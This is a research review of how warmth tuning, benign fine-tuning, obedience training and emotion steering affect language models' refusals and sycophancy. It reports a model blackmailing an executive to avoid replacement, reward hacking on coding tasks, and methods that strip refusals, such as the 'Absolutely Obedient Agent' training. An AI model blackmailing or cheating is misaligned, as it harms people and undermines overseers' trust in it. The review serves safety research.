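*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) examines Replika, a companion app in public use that is designed for friendship and romance. The researchers held long conversations with it while playing users with various psychological difficulties. For one persona, they analysed 372 replies and judged 26.6% of them harmful. Only five replies redirected the user or set a boundary, and none of those five was harmful. When a user described drinking every night to cope with flashbacks, Replika offered support for continuing to drink.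 But for a persona with an anxiety disorder, the scenarios written for that persona produced no harmful replies.

These failures resemble the ones critics of warm chatbots worry about, in which a companion supports whatever the user is already doing. They are closer to sycophancy than to a jailbreak, since the user described a harmful habit and was not trying to get around a safeguard. The researchers tested the finished app, so their results can't separate the effect of its warmth from the effects of the underlying model or other training.

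### A warmer model from a leading developer

Small research models may be poor guides to the commercial models most people use, which receive much more safety training. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-5.1* (2025) describes the ChatGPT model GPT-5.1 Instant as "warmer by default and more conversational" than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports the model's safety results.

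For the jailbreak test, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful prompts and used automatic graders to check whether the output broke its policies. Checking for forbidden content avoids the problem with refusal phrases. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant gave safe replies 68.3% of the time, the October version 85.0%, and the warmer GPT-5.1 Instant 97.6%.

OpenAI also tested the models on difficult conversations based on real use, many of them very long and containing bad replies from older models. GPT-5.1 Instant improved on the October version in seven of thirteen categories, including hate, harassment and help with violent crime. It did slightly worse in five, with the largest drops in mental health (from 94.4% to 88.3% safe) and emotional reliance, or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot (from 98.6% to 94.5%). A warmer manner could plausibly make attachment more likely, but the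 figures do not show that it did.

The result was less favourable for the other new model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, whose default tone OpenAI also made "warmer and more empathetic". Its jailbreak score fell only slightly, from 97.4% to 96.7%, but it scored lower than its predecessor in ten of the thirteen categories. Most of these drops were small, though its harassment score fell from 81.5% to 74.7%. OpenAI described the declines in harassment, hateful language and sexual content as light and said it was working on them.

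Neither result isolates the effect of warmth, because OpenAI changed the models in other ways at the same time. For example, it improved how well they follow instructions and let GPT-5.1 Instant reason before answering harder questions. The safety training may have changed too. GPT-5.1 Instant shows that a developer can release a warmer model that is also much harder to jailbreak, but a version without the added warmth might have been safer still.

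## Whether the cause is warmth, obedience or fine-tuning itself

A warmth-tuned model may refuse less often for reasons other than warmth. Any further training can weaken refusals, even when the data are harmless. Warmth tuning may also teach a model to do whatever users want, which a model can learn without sounding warm.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models of the time on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 scored each reply for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies with the worst score:

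| Model | Alpaca: before / after | Dolly: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% / 31.8% | 4.5% / 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% / 16.1% | 0.6% / 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes. The models might have forgotten some of their safety training, or training purely for helpfulness might have worked against it.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* describes a much larger experiment from November 2026, with 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. The researchers counted refusal as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. In the main part of the experiment, on seven of the models, training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, training on Dolly in 18, and training on a set of programming instructions in 15.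 The median increases in harmful compliance were 22, 22 and 15 points, respectively. Training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions had little effect, except that the mathematics problems weakened refusal in one model.

The chatbot conversations that researchers use for warmth tuning are more like Alpaca than like exam questions. In the matched experiment by Cheung and Yang, warmth tuning raised the jailbreak rate by 13.7 points for SmolLM3 and 8.7 points for Qwen. In the November experiment, which mostly used the same learning rate, tuning on harmless instructions with no added warmth typically produced larger increases. The comparison is rough because the models and scoring methods differ, but fine-tuning alone could account for the increases in both SmolLM3 and Qwen.

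It explains the decreases less easily. Mistral's jailbreak rate fell by 24.7 points after warmth tuning, whereas none of the 138 versions in the November experiment reduced harmful compliance by more than 6 points. However, most of those models complied with few harmful requests to begin with, so they had little room to improve.

Cheung and Yang report only one figure for each model and dataset, so chance may also explain some of the differences they found. When the November researchers repeated the same training with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples, harmful compliance varied by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

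The November researchers also investigated why refusals weaken. For each original model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe worked as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The fine-tuned models had therefore not lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, which contradicts the forgetting explanation.

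The change appeared slightly later, at the last position before the reply begins. There, the probe's separation between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in versions that kept refusing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts an output-side mechanism that produces refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes another explanation, in which a safe model's weights lie in a "safe basin" and training for a new task moves them out of it. The probe results fit a broken link between detecting harm and refusing, but they don't prove it, because a probe shows what information the activations contain, not how the model uses it.

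### Training on a style

Warmth tuning teaches a style, and learning a style may itself weaken refusals. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) added style requests, such as "Create a list to" or "Write a poem to", to harmless instructions. They trained models on the results and tested them on harmful requests in several styles. Jailbreak rates rose most when the harmful request asked for the style the model had learned. Training on lists also made models more likely to answer harmful requests in other styles.

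Xiao and colleagues then tested whether refusal examples in the training data prevent this. The table shows how many percentage points the jailbreak rate of Llama-3.1-8B changed after training on 10,000 examples in one style, when the harmful requests asked for that style:

| Style | No refusals added | Ordinary refusals added | Refusals in the same style added |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
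| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Computer code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Fifty refusals in the matching style were enough to keep the model at least as safe as before. Ordinary refusals worked for some styles, but the model still became much less safe for poems and legal documents.

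Qi and colleagues found a smaller benefit in 2023. Mixing 250 refusals into the Alpaca training data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of very harmful replies after training from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 refusals the rate was 22.1%, still far above the 5.5% measured before training. The benefit may have been smaller partly because they did not match the style of the refusals to the rest of the data.

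Xiao and colleagues did not test warmth. Their users asked for a style, such as a poem or a list, while a warm model sounds warm without being asked. For a warm model, the nearest equivalent of a request that matches the training style might be an emotional message like those in its training data, but nobody has tested this. The results from Xiao and colleagues do suggest that the warm refusals in the training data of Ibrahim and colleagues may have helped because they matched the style of the other replies.

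### Obedience

Qi and colleagues also tested what happens when a model learns to be obedient. They wrote ten training examples in which the model takes on a new identity called AOA, short for "Absolutely Obedient Agent". In some examples it describes this identity. In others it carries out harmless instructions, such as writing something funny about cats, after announcing that it is the user's obedient agent. None of the examples contained harmful material. The share of replies with the worst harm score rose steeply with the number of passes through the ten examples:

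| Model | Before training | 3 passes | 5 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 7.3% | 49.1% | 87.3% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0% | 54.2% | 72.1% | 68.2% |

In these tests, every model received a system prompt telling it to be absolutely obedient, and every request began by addressing it as AOA. The original models scored 0% under the same conditions, so the prompt alone was not enough. But Qi and colleagues did not report how the obedient models behaved under an ordinary prompt. The training may have taught them to obey mainly when someone used the new name.

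Even so, ten examples of obedience weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals far more than fine-tuning on Alpaca did, which raised its harmfulness rate to 31.8%. The examples contained no sympathy or reassurance, so a model can lose most of its refusals by learning obedience without warmth. In the Oxford experiment, models became warmer but still refused blunt harmful requests about as often as before. These results suggest that obedience is more dangerous than warmth, although the experiments used different models and training settings.

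Steering experiments also suggest that obedience is the cause. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found a direction for a "compliant" persona in two models' activations. Adding it to Llama-3.1-8B cut refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42% of the replies were clear compliance, and 56% were incoherent or only partly harmful. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

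The result is less surprising given how Zhong and Li found the direction. Their prompts included one asking for detailed information with "no warnings or caveats", so "compliant" already meant something close to "doesn't refuse". They also extracted directions for nurturing, supportive, patient and diplomatic personas, which are much closer to warmth. They measured how these directions affected hostility, emotional attunement and coherence, but did not report their effect on refusals.

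Chatbots can be warmer without being more deferential in ordinary conversation too. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares a default chatbot with chatbots told to reply like a friend or like a therapist. Both were more soothing than the default. The friend endorsed the user's view of the situation more than the default did, while the therapist endorsed it less and more often offered another way of looking at it. A developer who asks for a "warm friend" may therefore get more agreement than one who asks for a "warm therapist".

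### Sycophancy and pressure from the user

Learning to please users is a milder form of deference than absolute obedience. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) trained three Qwen3.5 models on equal parts sycophantic replies and Alpaca examples. They gave the models 296 harmful requests, each with an added sentence that used praise, trust, dependence or disappointment to urge the model to comply. Refusal rates fell by 7.8 percentage points in the smallest model and by 25.3 and 27.7 points in the two larger ones.

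This is some of the best evidence that sycophancy can weaken resistance to harmful requests, but the experiment has two complications. Half of the training data came from Alpaca. Training on Alpaca can weaken refusals by itself, and Wang and colleagues did not train a version on Alpaca alone for comparison. Their definition of sycophancy also included giving in to harmful requests as one of seven kinds, so the model may have learned some harmful compliance directly from the sycophantic replies.

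Sycophancy had much less effect on refusals of harmful requests when the user applied no pressure. Wang and colleagues used a training technique that made the models learn less sycophancy from the same data. In the largest model, it reduced sycophancy by 53.5 points but raised refusals of plain requests by only 1.7. In the smallest, sycophancy fell by 43 points and refusals fell by 7.1. When the user applied pressure, selected versions trained this way regained much of the lost refusal, including about 95% in the largest model. Sycophancy therefore seems to matter most when a user gives the model a social reason to comply. A test with blunt requests, like the one in the Oxford study, would probably miss this effect.

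Training a model to be helpful without teaching it to refuse can also make it sycophantic. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examines models trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. Most of them were sycophantic, among other problems, but further training on the model's character could reduce these problems.

### Status and assigned roles

Models also comply slightly more when they play someone of lower status. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had models play pairs such as a school principal and a teacher, or a head chef and a sous chef. One character made an unsafe request of the other. The table shows how often the other character complied:

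| Model | Request from lower-status character | Request from higher-status character | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% | 3.4 |
| Phi-3-Med | 6.4% | 8.7% | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% | 2.2 |

The differences all go in the same direction, but they are far smaller than the effect of obedience training. Some of the unsafe requests were also mild, such as asking for a dirty joke. Vijjini and colleagues conclude that the effect shrinks in larger models, but these figures barely support that. The two Llama models had almost the same gap, and GPT-4.1 had the widest. In a separate comparison of model sizes, they report a gap of 1.1 points for the larger Llama model instead of 2.1.

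The model's status relative to the user could still complicate experiments on warmth. A system prompt describing a devoted companion who lives to make the user happy casts the model as both warm and subordinate, so any increase in compliance might come from either.

Giving a model any persona may also make it refuse less often. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) used language models as participants in classic psychology experiments and found that they refused much less often with either of two personas than with none. The researchers say they cannot tell whether any persona would have had the same effect, and suggest testing one that consists only of a name. Experiments that use a system prompt to make a model warm need a similar control, such as an equally detailed persona with a neutral manner.

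### The comparison that would isolate warmth

To isolate the effect of warmth, researchers would need to compare the untuned model with three fine-tuned versions of it. All three would be trained on the same conversations with the same settings, but with replies in a warm, cold or neutral style. The model that writes the warm and cold replies would also produce the neutral ones, by rewriting each original reply without changing its tone, because rewriting can itself change the data.

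If $J$ is a version's jailbreak rate, the total change after warmth tuning splits into two parts:

$$J_{\text{warm}} - J_{\text{untuned}} = (J_{\text{neutral}} - J_{\text{untuned}}) + (J_{\text{warm}} - J_{\text{neutral}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of training on these conversations, and the second is the effect of making the replies warmer. Suppose the rates were 10% for the untuned model, 22% for the neutral version and 25% for the warm one. Comparing only the untuned and warm models would suggest that warmth added 15 points, when 12 came from the training. The cold version helps show whether the remaining 3 points are specific to warmth. If its rate were also 25%, those points might come from any marked change of tone.

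The two main experiments on refusals have completed only half of this comparison:

| Version | Results on harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Untuned | Ibrahim and colleagues; Cheung and Yang |
| Warm | Ibrahim and colleagues; Cheung and Yang |
| Cold | Neither |
| Neutral rewrite | Neither |

Ibrahim and colleagues trained three cold models, but their article gives refusal rates only for the original and warm versions. Cheung and Yang trained no cold models. They trained a nearly neutral version on unchanged chatbot replies, but rewrote the users' messages to sound disagreeable. That version was safer than the warm one in most comparisons, though either the replies or the users' messages could explain the difference. Shi and colleagues did not change the users' messages in their control, but they used it to study accuracy.

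The easiest next step would be to test the existing cold models. The Oxford researchers used identical settings for warm and cold tuning of Qwen-32b and Llama-70b, so any difference in refusals would come from the training data. The test should include disguised requests, borderline requests and requests with emotional pressure. Researchers should also train each version several times, because single runs could not detect a 3-point effect if the random seed alone typically changes the result by 5 points.

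People should score the replies without knowing which version wrote them, though an AI judge could do most of the scoring if it ignores tone. Researchers could test this by checking whether the judge's labels change when the same refusals are worded warmly or coldly. In the November experiment, two AI judges from different developers sorted replies into refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text. In 98.7% of cases, they agreed on whether the reply complied. This is encouraging, but both judges could share a bias about tone.

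Even this design would not separate warmth from deference if the warm replies also agreed with users more. Researchers could address this by training two warm versions of the model, one that endorses users' views and one that questions them. If only the first became easier to jailbreak, the cause would be deference rather than warmth.

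## What happens when a model is steered toward positive emotion

Researchers can use steering to test more directly whether something like a good mood changes a model's decisions. Steering toward happy or loving emotions has made models agree with users more readily and, in some experiments, refuse less often. But several results conflict, and how energetic the emotion is seems to affect refusals at least as much as how pleasant it is.

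### Finding and adding an emotion direction

Researchers find an emotion direction, $v$, the same way they find a warmth direction. They average a model's activations over texts that express the emotion, then subtract its average activations over neutral texts. To steer the model, they again replace its activations $h$ with $h + \alpha v$.

Suppose a model's activations contained only two numbers, averaging (3, 2) for joyful texts and (1, 1) for neutral ones. The joy direction would be the difference, (2, 1). If the model computed (0, 4) while reading a request, steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ would change this to (1, 4.5), and $\alpha = -0.5$ would change it to (−1, 3.5). Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

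In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used a variant of this method on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write about 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions instead of a neutral average. The resulting directions responded to meaning as well as emotional vocabulary. For example, their activity changed when the dose of a painkiller in an otherwise identical message went from safe to dangerous. The researchers stress that the directions represent concepts of emotions and don't imply that the model feels emotions.

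Research teams measure the steering strength $\alpha$ on different scales, so a value of 0.1 in one experiment may steer the model much more strongly than 0.1 in another.

### An early result with happiness

One of the earliest experiments, reported in *Representation Engineering* (2023), also produced the most dramatic result. Without steering, Llama 2 Chat 13B complied with none of 500 harmful instructions. It complied with all of them when researchers added a happiness direction, and still with none when they added a sadness direction. The researchers linked this to evidence on mood in humans, including Milberg and Clark's finding that people comply more in a good mood than in a bad one.

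The published examples complicate the comparison. In response to a request about killing someone, the happy version produced an expression of excitement about helping and the start of an answer. The sad version produced an apology and a plea not to be left alone, which neither helped nor refused. If sadness keeps a model from answering any request, its compliance rate will be 0% regardless of how sadness affects refusal.

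### Agreement, blackmail and cheating in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues tested Claude's sycophancy toward users who made very unlikely claims. Adding the happy, loving or calm direction made it more sycophantic. Subtracting any of the three made it less sycophantic but also harsher, meaning needlessly critical.

In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future and had become afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explained coincidence and selective memory, and suggested a way to test the belief. With the loving direction added, it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to paint hopeful scenes instead. With the direction subtracted, it gave much the same explanation as the unsteered model, but more bluntly.

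This steering result is the closest to the Oxford finding that warm models agree more with false beliefs, because love resembles warmth more than joy does and Claude was answering in free text. The loving direction was also active without steering while Claude was reassuring a user, and became less active as Claude began to disagree.

Calm had a very different effect in two other tests. In the first, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a company's email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering toward calm reduced this to 0%, while steering away from calm raised it to 66% and steering toward desperation raised it to 72%.

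In the second test, researchers gave Claude programming tasks whose requirements it could not honestly meet, to see whether it would cheat (known as reward hacking). It cheated in about 65% of runs when they steered it strongly away from calm, and in about 10% when they steered it strongly toward calm.

The happy and sad directions both reduced blackmail, so pleasantness doesn't explain the results. Simple relaxation doesn't explain them either, because subtracting nervousness, which might seem similar to adding calm, made blackmail more common, and the model then expressed few moral reservations. Perhaps some nervousness helps a model hesitate before doing harm.

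Blackmail and cheating also differ from harmful compliance, since no user asked for either. The three behaviours in Sofroniew and colleagues' steering case studies don't include refusal of harmful requests. Their closest evidence is a test of stated preferences, in which Claude chose between pairs of activities that ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. They used these choices to rate each activity with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Adding a "blissful" direction while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, this would turn an even choice into one that the activity wins about 77% of the time. A "hostile" direction lowered scores by 303 points.

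Positive emotion can therefore strengthen a model's preference for an option. But these averages combine many kinds of activity, and a model that states a preference for a harmful task may still refuse to do it.

*Gemotions*, an open replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, found a weaker effect of calm. It ran a version of the blackmail scenario 100 times in each condition. The model blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs without steering, 82% with calm added and 91% with calm subtracted. The differences are in the same direction as Claude's, but even the largest, between 82% and 91%, falls just short of statistical significance (p ≈ .06). The replication's steering experiments covered only blackmail, so they don't show whether the sycophancy result holds for other models.

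### Joy and jailbreaks

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, tested harmful requests directly. They built a benchmark, PsySET, that measures how well researchers can give a model an emotion or personality trait and what side effects follow. Their main tests used Llama 3.1 8B. They excluded steering methods that brought the model's average fluency score below 4 out of 5.

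Making the model joyful, either by adding a joy direction or by prompting, made it easier to jailbreak and less likely to refuse. Because both methods had this effect, it is less likely to be a side effect of either one.

In one example, a user asked where to find protected species to poach and added an irrelevant rule about wording. The unsteered model and a version steered toward anger both refused. The version steered toward joy cheerfully listed gorillas, whales, sea turtles and manatees, along with the regions where they live. It clearly failed to refuse, but the list would be of little use to a poacher because any wildlife guide contains the same information.

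Steering the model toward joy made its language less toxic than the unsteered model's, even when it was jailbroken, though it made the model worse in other respects. A developer who checked only for rude or hateful wording could therefore conclude that steering toward joy had made the model safer.

Steering the model toward either joy or anger made it less likely to correct a false claim built into a question. Since anger had the same effect as joy, the cause may have been strong emotion in general rather than pleasant emotion in particular. The scoring may also explain part of the effect, because Banayeeanzade and colleagues used language models to grade this test and warn that such graders often misjudge highly emotional answers, even correct ones.

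The personality results give less support to the idea that agreeableness weakens refusal. The researchers highlight that adding an agreeableness direction made the model endorse stereotypes more often, but they link weaker jailbreak resistance only to neuroticism, and only when they trained it into the model by fine-tuning. They also note that chat models already score high on agreeableness, which limits how much steering can raise it.

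### Arousal and refusals

Joy is both pleasant (high valence) and excited (high arousal), so an experiment with a joy direction cannot show which quality matters. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They computed directions for 27 emotions from a large collection of labelled texts, asked the model to rate the emotions' names for valence and arousal, and looked for two perpendicular directions that matched the ratings. Moving along either direction should increase one quality in the text without increasing the other.

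Arousal had the clearer effect on refusals. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The middle column gives the share of requests for which the model's most probable first word was one typical of refusals:

| Change in arousal ($\alpha$) | Refusal word most probable | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 97% | 93.5% |
| −0.10 | 94% | 90.0% |
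| None | 91% | 86.5% |
| +0.10 | 88% | 82.5% |
| +0.30 | 68% | 59.5% |

Random directions changed the refusal rate by no more than 2 or 3 points, so the model wasn't simply reacting to any disturbance.

At a strength of 0.45, refusals fell to about 5%, but this figure is misleading because between 29% and 71% of replies under arousal steering at that strength were broken text, depending on the test and the direction of the change. Broken text is not a refusal, but it gives no harmful help either. At strengths up to 0.20, under 2% of replies were broken. The fall in refusals to 59.5% occurred at a strength between 0.20 and 0.45.

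The result for Qwen3-14B is more convincing. Sun and colleagues needed a much larger $\alpha$ to affect this model, but raising arousal then cut its refusals from 89.5% to 67.0%, and only 0.5% of its replies were broken. Qwen3-8B showed the same fall, though 17% of its replies were broken.

Valence affected refusals less consistently. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, making Llama more pleasant reduced refusals from 8% to 2%, and making it less pleasant raised them to 55%. The pattern was less clear on the other two question sets. If excitement lowers refusals more reliably than pleasantness does, a gentle chatbot may be safer than an upbeat one, even if users find both warm.

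Lowering arousal also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested this on OKTest, another set of harmless questions. The unsteered model refused 20% of them, and with the strongest reduction in arousal it refused 86%. Refusals of harmful requests rose only from about 87% to 94%, so the gap shrank from 67 points to 8. Many replies were broken at this strength, but the direction of the change suggests that lower arousal made the model refuse indiscriminately rather than recognize harm better.

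### The account through refusal words

Sun and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't rely on an analogy with human mood. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and its refusals tend to start with the same word. Llama's refusals began with "I" 83% of the time, usually as part of "I can't", compared with only about 5% of its helpful replies. Helpful replies often began with "Here" or "Yes".

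In the model's internal representation, words typical of refusals, such as "I can't", lie toward the unpleasant and calm end, while words typical of compliance, such as "Here", lie toward the pleasant end. Adding a pleasant or excited direction could therefore make "Here" more probable and "I can't" less so. Once the model has written "Here", it is likely to continue with an answer.

On this account, steering makes the model more likely to produce cheerful-sounding words, some of which happen to lead into harmful help. It doesn't make the model less careful or more eager to please.

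The researchers tested this by clamping. They recorded the scores that Llama gave to 21 words typical of refusal or compliance at the start of its reply, then held those scores fixed for the rest of the reply. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused:

| | No steering | Arousal lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.5% | 90.0% |
| 21 typical words fixed | 26.0% | 44.0% |
| 21 random words fixed | 86.5% | 90.0% |

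Fixing the typical words removed most refusals, so the model evidently relies on them to complete a refusal. The figures don't support Sun and colleagues' other conclusion, that the effect of steering collapses when these words are fixed. Lowering arousal raised refusals by 3.5 points normally and by 18 points with the words fixed. Refusals had little room to rise in the normal case, but the 18-point increase means that steering still had an effect with the words fixed. Steering might have changed the words' scores before the researchers fixed them, or it might have acted on something else.

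The word positions also don't fully fit the results. In the averages Sun and colleagues report, refusal and compliance words differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal. Valence should therefore affect refusals more strongly, but arousal had the more consistent effect. Sun and colleagues also report an angle for the difference that would place it mainly along arousal, which is hard to reconcile with those averages.

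Refusal words are probably part of the explanation, though Sun and colleagues acknowledge that steering might also affect how a model plans its reply. The effect on refusal words helps explain why a change of tone might alter a language model's decision when it need not alter a person's. A doctor can decide to say no and then choose a kind way to say it, but a model that starts writing kindly may have made a refusal less likely before it reaches the decision.

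### Two joy directions with opposite effects

Sun and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B with directions for individual emotions, and their results contradict PsySET. Adding the joy direction raised refusals on HarmBench from 86.5% to 95.5%. PsySET used the same model, and the joy directions that worked best in it came from the same collection of labelled texts.

In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, steering toward other emotions also raised refusals, as joy did. At the same strength, anger, disgust, excitement, fear and sadness each raised them to between 94% and 96%. Such different emotions probably had this same effect because their directions have something in common.

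The method could easily give the joy and sadness directions a common element. In the two-number example, joyful texts averaged (3, 2) and neutral texts (1, 1). Suppose sad texts averaged (3, 0). Subtracting the neutral average gives a joy direction of (2, 1) and a sadness direction of (2, −1). Both increase the first number, which separates emotional text from neutral text, and only the second number separates joy from sadness. If increasing the first number makes refusal more likely, adding either direction will produce more refusals, even if joy itself has the opposite effect.

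Sun and colleagues subtracted the average of all the emotions before computing the valence and arousal directions, which removed this common element. That may be why raising arousal lowered refusals while adding joy or excitement raised them. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted a similar average in the Claude experiments.

Other evidence suggests that emotional text does encourage refusal. *EmoRSS* (2026) reports that emotional wording makes models refuse more harmless requests, and that steering against the resulting shift in activations reduces this effect. Sun and colleagues found that putting bad news, such as the loss of a family home, before a request moved Llama's activations toward unpleasant, calm emotion and could increase refusals by 30%.

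This doesn't explain why joy lowered refusals in PsySET. One possible reason is that the two teams' directions represent different speakers' emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude represents the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion along almost unrelated directions. Sun and colleagues built their direction from activations at the last position of each text and added it at every layer. In PsySET, Banayeeanzade and colleagues averaged activations over all positions, added the resulting direction at two middle layers, and chose their settings by how well the model then expressed the emotion. The PsySET direction may have made the model speak joyfully, while Sun and colleagues' direction may have made it react as if it had just read something emotional. A warm persona is closer to the former, so PsySET is probably the better guide to it. But no one has tested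 this explanation, and the two teams also used different harmful prompts.

### Agreeable and sceptical roles

Researchers can find directions for roles in the same way as for emotions. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, took ready-made directions for three sceptical roles and three agreeable ones, each computed as the difference between the model playing the role and the model as its usual assistant. They measured sycophancy with philosophical questions on which the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers. Gemma 2 27B chose the user's answer 59.7% of the time without steering. Steering toward each role changed this as follows:

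| Role | Change in sycophancy (points) |
|---|---|
| Skeptic | −9.6 |
| Judge | −9.3 |
| Devil's Advocate | −8.7 |
| Pacifist | +0.3 |
| Collaborator | +1.7 |
| Peacekeeper | +1.8 |
| Average of ten random directions | +3.0 |

The sceptical roles reduced sycophancy about as much as a direction built for that purpose, which lowered it by 8.9 points. The agreeable roles barely increased sycophancy, and did so less than random directions.

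The sceptical roles also reduced sycophancy in Qwen 3 32B, but that model was a poor test of the agreeable roles. It already sided with the user 84% of the time, the Pacifist direction made it produce repetitive nonsense, and the researchers ended up steering away from the other two roles.

This does not necessarily conflict with the finding by Shah and colleagues that most models agree more when they play more agreeable characters. In their experiment too, even agreeable characters often agreed less than the plain assistant did. A chat model may already be so agreeable by default that an agreeable role can raise its agreement only slightly, while a sceptical role can lower it a lot. If so, a developer who makes a finished chatbot slightly more agreeable may see little change in sycophancy, while one who starts with a blunter model might see a larger change.

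A role's name also doesn't reliably indicate what its direction contains. In Gemma, the Judge direction was more similar to the Peacekeeper direction than to those of the other two sceptical roles, but unlike Peacekeeper, it lowered sycophancy. Some behaviours may have no simple direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding none for the tendency to back down when a user objects.

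Tests with fixed answers can also be misleading. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a model that researchers had steered so strongly toward sycophancy that it favoured the answer "Agree" even when disagreeing was the flattering answer, as it was on a third of the test questions. Its measured sycophancy fell on those questions, although it was still strongly sycophantic when it answered freely. An agreeable role could similarly make a model more flattering in conversation without changing which of two answers it picks.

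### Calm and low arousal

Sun and colleagues also measured sycophancy, and their results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that adding calm made Claude more sycophantic. Lowering arousal made Llama less sycophantic, reducing the share of political questions on which it sided with the user from 78% to 61%. Raising arousal increased that share to 84%.

The most likely explanation is that calm differs from low arousal. Calm is pleasant as well as quiet, whereas the arousal direction is meant to leave pleasantness unchanged. *Gemotions* offers some support for this. It reports that, after valence, the main difference among emotions in Gemma separated serene and peaceful emotions from stubborn and vindictive ones, and did not match arousal well. Adding calm may therefore also make a model less willing to oppose anyone.

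A made-up calculation shows how both findings could be true. Suppose sycophancy rises by 10 points for each unit of valence and by 5 points for each unit of arousal, and that calm raises valence by 0.6 units and lowers arousal by 0.5:

$$(10 \times 0.6) + (5 \times -0.5) = 6 - 2.5 = 3.5 \text{ points}$$

The calculation therefore implies that calm increases sycophancy, even though low arousal alone reduces it. The evidence on valence only partly supports this. Making Llama less pleasant cut its agreement on the political questions from 78% to 47%, as expected. But on a survey about language research, agreement fell from 97% to 85% when the researchers made the model more pleasant, and to 91% when they made it less pleasant.

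The tests also measured different kinds of agreement. Llama answered multiple-choice opinion questions, while Claude wrote full replies to people with improbable beliefs. Steering toward calm may make a model's replies gentler and so less likely to contradict such people, an effect that a multiple-choice test would hardly detect. Researchers could settle this by steering one model toward calm, sadness and pure low arousal and scoring its free replies.

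### From steering to training

Steering experiments can show that a pattern inside a model influences its behaviour, but not that warmth tuning strengthens that pattern. A model might learn warm phrases without becoming more "loving" or "joyful" internally, or it might change too little to affect its decisions. Llama's refusals fell by only 4 points at an arousal strength of 0.10, where its text was still sound, and warmth tuning might shift a model less than steering at that strength does.

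Steering usually acts on both the user's message and the reply, so it can change how a model interprets a request. Warmth tuning, by contrast, might mainly change how the model phrases its answer.

A model's tone doesn't reliably show what has changed inside it. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude toward desperation, it cheated more often on programming tasks, but its writing showed no clear sign of desperation. To learn what warmth tuning does, researchers would have to compare activations before and after training, as Cheung and Yang did with directions for warmth and compliance. Researchers could then subtract the loving direction from a warm model's activations while it runs. If the model's extra errors and agreement disappeared, the direction would very likely be part of the cause.

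Ordinary training can move a model along these directions. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training and found that its activations had shifted away from playful, exuberant and enthusiastic emotions and toward reflective and brooding ones. When a user called the model basically perfect, the earlier version sounded flattered, though it denied being perfect. The post-trained version replied that the praise was inaccurate and made it uncomfortable. Post-training also made the model less likely to choose unsafe tasks, but it changed many other things at the same time, so the shift in emotion may not have contributed to the safer choices.

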